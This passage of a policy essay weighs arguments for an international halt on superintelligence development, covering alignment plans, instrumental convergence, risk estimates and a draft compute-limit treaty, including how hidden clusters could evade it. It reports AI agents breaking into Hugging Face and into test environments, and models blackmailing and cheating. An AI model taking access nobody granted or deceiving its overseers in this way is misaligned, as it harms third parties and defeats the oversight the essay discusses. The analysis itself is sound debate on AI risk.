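In both physics cases, physicists assessed the risk before the experiment went ahead, which supports Stewart's view of who should have to prove safety. But they could do this because they understood the physics, and he acknowledges in the post that AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the risk. Without one, asking a company to demonstrate safety in practice means asking it to stop until someone finds one. Stewart would welcome that, but someone who opposes stopping has little reason to accept his burden of proof.

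The closest precedent is probably genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists couldn't calculate the chance that they would create a deadly pathogen, so a committee led by Paul Berg asked for a moratorium on certain experiments, and biologists observed it. A conference in 1975 let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which the authorities gradually relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe. Berg later said that biologists had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible without data. This precedent supports Stewart's case because the moratorium came first, though it also supports Amodei's a little because biologists then learned what was safe by doing experiments.

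Stewart's harshest comparison is between OpenAI and the tobacco and oil industries. His response to OpenAI quotes a 1954 advertisement in which the tobacco industry questioned the statistics on lung cancer, and a 1997 one in which Mobil said that scientists would know more about global warming within a decade. He thinks OpenAI also uses uncertainty as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The reasoning is similar, since in each case companies say that nobody knows yet and carry on. But tobacco companies hid what they knew, whereas Amodei writes openly about AI exterminating humanity, and Anthropic publicised the blackmail results itself.

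Stewart seems to know that the comparison has limits. He called deliberate deceit the "most cynical interpretation" when talking to Shapira, and said Amodei might not be consciously responding to his financial incentives. Motivated reasoning is a much more plausible explanation than a cover-up, but it is very hard to test, and one could suspect it in anybody with a stake in the argument, including people whose job is to warn about AI.

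### Fast progress and trial and error

OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a "discontinuous moment", but now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous" world, it says, it can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI also expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and says this will likely change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s.

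Stewart called this "doublespeak". Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data. Such progress would be predictable, but he doesn't think that makes it safe if "the thing you can predict is that the situation will be insane". If OpenAI instead uses "continuous" to mean slow and gradual, it contradicts its own forecast.

OpenAI could also mean that each system will be only somewhat more capable than the last, however quickly the next one follows. I think this reading fits its wording best, and it resolves the contradiction. The danger remains, though, because a company that releases systems faster has less time to learn from each. Amodei, who says powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further, at least proposes a way to get more time. He wants to deny chips to autocracies so that democracies can build more carefully.

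Mowshowitz was kinder than Stewart in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thought OpenAI's document was mostly very good and agreed that, with proper precautions, releasing models and learning from them was the right approach for now. He worries about a sudden change after which the old safety methods stop working, perhaps just as AI becomes capable enough for a failure to be disastrous. He thinks iterative deployment is a good idea only if the company also uses it to learn when to stop. Amodei shares some of this worry and expects hidden flaws from training to be especially likely when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful.

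Stewart also pointed out that OpenAI left out difficulties it had previously acknowledged. OpenAI cites its June 2022 finding that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws as an example of a safety method that improves with more capable AI. A year after that research, when OpenAI announced its superalignment team, formed to align superintelligence, it wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". On its page, OpenAI also recommends monitoring, containment and fail-safes for powerful agents. In 2015 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he wasn't very optimistic about such measures "for anything except accidental errors", because humans would always be the weak link.

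OpenAI says it needs methods that "improve rather than break" as AI gets smarter, so it hasn't hidden the problem entirely. But a reader would not learn that the company had recently said its existing methods would fail.

### Getting AI to solve alignment

OpenAI believes that greater intelligence "can be harnessed to align superintelligence", though it adds that this is "not yet proven". In his response, Stewart identifies this as the central assumption and gives two reasons to distrust it. He argues that nobody knows how to make an AI that is able to solve the alignment problem, and that, because the problem is unsolved, nobody knows how to make one that will reliably try.

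The second reason leads to his threshold argument. As AI becomes steadily more capable, at some level it could solve alignment, and at some level it could cause a global catastrophe. OpenAI's plan works only if the first level is lower than the second, with enough of a gap for developers to stop in between. If AI reaches the dangerous level first, the plan is lethal. Stewart says nobody knows where either level is, how far apart they are, or whether they are meaningfully different.

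One possible reply is that AI could help without solving the whole problem. Weaker systems might do pieces of the work while people check them, although OpenAI said in 2023 that people can't reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are. Another reply is that how dangerous an AI is depends on what it can reach as well as how clever it is. OpenAI suggests using constrained environments, or releasing technologies that an AI has developed while keeping the AI itself back. If that works, it widens the gap between the level at which AI becomes useful for this work and the level at which it becomes dangerous. Neither reply shows that the gap is wide enough. I think this is Stewart's strongest argument because it doesn't rely on any particular estimate of the risk. It relies only on OpenAI not knowing something its plan depends on, which OpenAI more or less admits.

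### Saying in advance what would stop them

If companies are waiting for evidence, Stewart wants them to say beforehand what evidence would make them stop. He told Shapira that vague criteria make it easy for people to convince themselves they haven't reached that point yet, especially when stopping would cost them massive wealth. Amodei's best answer is in a footnote about Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, where lines that seemed important in advance "turn out to be silly in retrospect". This is a fair warning against writing bad criteria, but someone who wanted to move a line after crossing it would say the same thing.

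In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in set off a wide debate, some of which appears in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

The incident was far from a world takeover, but the danger was concrete. It also undermines OpenAI's earlier assurance that it would probably test risky models in "secure, controlled settings", since it began during a test. Everyone survived and OpenAI learned something, as a defender of trial and error could point out, but another company bore part of the harm.

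OpenAI has become more candid in some ways. Its *Research and releases* lists a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six initial reports, and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western labs, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

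Anthropic has come closer to what Stewart asked for. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A company that relies on such expectations can't easily dismiss arguments about future AI as theoretical.

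Anthropic had named a threshold in advance and admitted to reaching it. Stewart also wants a company to stop when it reaches such a threshold.

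## His argument for an international halt

Stewart's case for a halt comes down to four steps:

1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. If anyone builds it with current methods, the result will probably be disastrous.
3. An international halt is possible.
4. Trying to get one is therefore better than not trying.

Stewart takes the first premise largely from the companies. He gave Shapira no date of his own, but pointed to Amodei's suggestion that powerful AI could be one to two years away. Mowshowitz, who is also very worried about AI, put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at less than 10 percent. Some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, but Stewart's argument doesn't depend on a particular date, because governments would have longer to negotiate if superintelligence were further off.

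### Why he expects a disaster

The second premise rests mainly on instrumental convergence. Someone who wants to cure a disease, win an election or build a cathedral will do better with money, allies and good health. Likewise, an AI would do better at almost any task if it had more computers and nobody switched it off. Stewart values the idea because it lets people guess some of the means a superintelligence would find useful, even though nobody can observe one yet or know what it will want.

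He doesn't accept that this is only theory, and told Shapira that people can observe the pattern "throughout nature, throughout games, throughout human society". He didn't give specific examples, but they are easy to find. Trees of many species compete for light, chess players protect their queens whichever checkmate they hope for, and people with little else in common want money.

Such cases show that power is useful, but not that every capable mind will seek it. Many clever people don't. A programming AI might know that seizing a datacentre would help it finish the job, and still just write the program. Stewart answers that companies want AI that makes scientific breakthroughs and plans strategy, which requires choosing actions by their results. He compares a general who has won battles with an actor who has played generals in films. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI to be good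 at finding plans that work, but a weaker reason to expect it to accept any plan that works, since real generals also obey orders.

Yudkowsky's point that many goals are no safer than one is easier to see with an example of his, a superintelligence that wants paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks. Its score might be

$$U = 2p + 3s + 1000c$$

where $p$, $s$ and $c$ are the numbers of each. More metal and energy would let it make more of all three, so the extra goals give it no reason to gather less. A different sort of goal could. If the AI also cared a great deal about never taking anything from people without their consent, stealing their metal would lower its score. Mowshowitz himself says that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict". What the goals are therefore matters much more than how many there are, which leads back to the alignment problem.

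Stewart also distrusts the friendly personas that companies give their models. He thinks developers start with a model nobody understands and do a little work to make it play a character, and that users can still jailbreak it (trick it out of that character). He worries that people at Anthropic could be so charmed by Claude that they forget how alien it might be.

Even a sincere persona might not last. Stewart said he would probably make a version of himself that wanted less sugar and was less addicted to Twitter if he could, and he sees no reason an AI wouldn't do the same with its own conflicting desires. That could turn out well or badly, depending on which desires it kept. He accepts that a capable enough AI could probably pass its values on to its successors, so he still wants to know what those values really are.

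Amodei thinks real models are "vastly more psychologically complex" than this theory assumes, but he doesn't think complexity makes them safe. He expects some AI behaviour to be coherent and persistent, and some to be destructive. He calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability "a recipe for existential danger". He also doubts that good AIs could reliably keep bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and those methods could fail everywhere at once. He and Stewart agree that a disaster is possible, but disagree about how likely it is and what to do.

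In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject far more of the argument. They were replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, but Stewart relies on much of the same reasoning. They object that a theory is untestable if it predicts what a future superintelligence will do but nothing about the systems that come before it. They say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They argue that dismissing an AI's friendly behaviour because it might be pretending is like suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of being a poisoner.

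Barnett and colleagues also think Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to compare AI training with evolution. Evolution shapes a mind only through genes, which don't store what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They therefore compare training with a human upbringing, which predicts people's values fairly well. They see blackmail, cheating and antisemitic outbursts by AIs as evidence of humanlike drives rather than alien ones.

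Their charge is fair against claims about hidden motives, but less so against instrumental convergence. If that idea is right, AIs trained to finish tasks should sometimes take access that nobody gave them, and researchers can look for this now. Stewart told Shapira that models had already broken into their test environments when a bug got in the way. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much bigger case. Neither case shows that AIs want power for its own sake, let alone that they would kill everyone. Humanlike drives wouldn't be very reassuring either, because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

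Barnett and colleagues do expose an inconsistency, though. Stewart wants companies to say what evidence would make them stop, but he didn't tell Shapira what evidence would make him less worried.

### His estimates

In February 2026, Stewart put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90 percent, and the chance of disaster if someone builds it with current techniques at over 90 percent. These two estimates can be combined. His 75 percent estimate can't be combined with them because it is for a future worth less than the past, which could still have people alive in it.

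As an illustration, assume that there is no risk at all unless someone builds superintelligence with current techniques. The overall risk is then the chance that someone does so, multiplied by the chance of disaster if they do. At the low end of Stewart's range, that gives

$$P(\text{built this way}) = \frac{0.60}{0.90} \approx 0.67$$

Humanity would have a 40 percent chance of surviving. About 33 points of that would come from nobody building superintelligence this way, and 7 from building it and surviving by luck. This matches Stewart's remark that most of his optimism comes from the possibility that people won't build it. The top of his range makes sense only if "over 90 percent" means well over 90 percent, since a figure of exactly 90 percent would imply that superintelligence is certain to be built.

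These numbers are judgements, and dividing one by another doesn't make them more reliable. But the case for a halt doesn't depend on them being right. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, which works on how a halt could operate, argue from a much lower figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

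### Chips and the draft treaty

Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges spontaneously from data and "raw computation". Stewart replied that "raw computation" understates what AI requires. He said that Amodei would be right if AI needed only water, but that it needs chips that are extremely difficult to make.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments could plausibly monitor a supply chain this narrow, although China is developing its own.

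Stewart wants critics to argue about the details of a halt, and he recommended the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues as a place to start. He praised the draft but didn't write it. Its main limits apply to training and are measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it |
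| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Further training of an AI that predates the treaty, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

The top limit is low compared with the roughly $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. They would allow exceptions for safer uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

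To enforce these limits, each country would have to find its chips and, within 120 days, move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AIs. Inspectors would watch for banned training, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model.

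The United States and China would also monitor each other with their own intelligence services. Member countries would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. An executive council could order up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, which would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Countries would normally answer violations with sanctions first, but as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb a datacentre, even in a country that had never joined. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters.

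The council is a weak point. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could order an inspection only if both agreed, so either could block inspections of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on spying and, if it found a threat, on the treaty's permission for any member to act alone. That permission might deter a small country, but using it against the United States or China would mean threatening a nuclear power.

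### How someone could get round it

The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so it matters how long one would take to reach the $10^{24}$ limit. The time is the number of operations divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip, and the share of that speed actually used. Scher and colleagues give a speed of 989 trillion operations a second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and assume that training uses half of it:

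$$t=\frac{10^{24}}{16\times(989\times10^{12})\times0.5}\approx1.26\times10^{8}\text{ seconds}\approx4\text{ years}$$

They give two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast. Two years is the better figure for judging the treaty, since someone cheating would presumably use the faster method, and it is long enough to deter most people. But the same cluster could reach the $10^{23}$ limit on retraining older models in 73 days, so that limit looks much easier to break in secret.

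Hidden datacentres are a bigger problem. The times below also assume 8-bit arithmetic and half of full speed. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find each cluster.

| H100s | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Allowed, so nobody would be looking |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult to find below this size |
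| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy to find |

A country that hid 1,000 chips for a year could do about 31 times the permitted amount of training. That would violate the draft treaty, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence, because the limit is below what companies had already used in 2025. The draft is better at stopping enormous projects than every violation. Whether that is enough depends on how much computing power a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows.

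More efficient algorithms would make all of this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a training run that now takes the small cluster two years would take it a week. They would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, though they admit that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them, but a handful of people trying a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

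The draft has also become dated. After one more year of threefold gains, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with about $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the safety margin below that model has probably gone. The treaty's technical body could lower the limit, but AI that speeds up AI research is harder to deal with. When Scher and colleagues were writing, it wasn't obvious that existing models could advance such research much just by running. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold for such acceleration was based on expectations, but it suggests that this may soon change. Once models can do this work, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures.

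### Whether governments would agree

Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is worth too much to them and nobody can enforce a deal.

His argument is strong against a halt by democracies alone. Scher and colleagues agree that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. For that reason, they propose a treaty that binds both countries. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this to a military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. But such allies already agree that the threat is real, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough.

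Countries that refused to join would be less of an obstacle. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold them back. Amodei would find this hard to dismiss because his own plan to keep chips from autocracies relies on the same bottleneck. He is also less cautious about predicting how governments will behave in a situation they have never faced than he is about alignment, where he warns against trusting neat stories about how AI will behave.

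Stewart told Shapira that calling coordination impossible is a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because if everyone expects the others to cheat, everyone will cheat. He also said that nobody solves the alignment problem by believing it is solved. These remarks are consistent, because a treaty depends on what its members expect of each other and a technical problem doesn't. However, members could trust each other and still fail to detect a hidden datacentre. Stewart said a halt "very well might fail" and that he was "not optimistic overall", but that it didn't take much optimism to think it was worth trying.

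That last step also depends on the assumption that trying won't make things worse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would take away the United States' lead, delay useful technology and give governments powers they could abuse. They think an unrestrained race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. These drawbacks are easy to accept for anyone who shares Stewart's estimates, but they could easily outweigh the benefit for someone who thinks the danger is small.

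A slower race might be easier to negotiate than a halt. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Such a deal would still need inspectors and a way to track chips. It would also end in superintelligence, so it would satisfy Stewart only if researchers learned to control it in time. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last for decades in case alignment takes that long.

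Amodei had moved somewhat by June 2026, though he was not asking for a halt. According to Good Morning America (2026), he now argued that AI models should be regulated globally, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos exploited thousands of software flaws in testing.

Neither the United States nor China had agreed to a halt by early December 2026. China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance, according to a memo that MIRI updated in October, but that is far short of agreeing to stop. Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, was the closest to what Stewart wants. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's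 capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
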